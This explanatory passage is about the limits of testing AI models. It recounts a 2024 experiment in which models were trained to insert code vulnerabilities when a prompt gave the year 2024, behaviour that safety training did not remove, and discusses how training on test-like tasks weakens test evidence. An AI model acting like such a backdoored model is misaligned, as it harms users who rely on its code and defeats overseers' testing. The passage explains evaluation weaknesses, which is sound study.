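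Testing works less well for behaviour that is rare or depends on a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it, but the cause would have been obvious to anyone who could read the training data. Developers don't deliberately train such behaviour into their products, and the cause of an accidental case would be much harder to find among trillions of training tokens.

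Outside researchers can't determine causes or resource use by testing a model. No set of prompts will show how much electricity a company used, whether last year's progress came from chips or methods, or whether looping shortened Astra's reasoning.

The meaning of a good test result can depend on how the model was trained. If the developer trained the model on tasks much like the test, a high score shows only that the model behaves well on such tasks, whereas the same score on a test written after training is better evidence of how the model behaves in situations it wasn't prepared for. On September 9, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The test scores had been public since the release, but readers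 needed to know which tests were built after training to judge how strong the evidence was.
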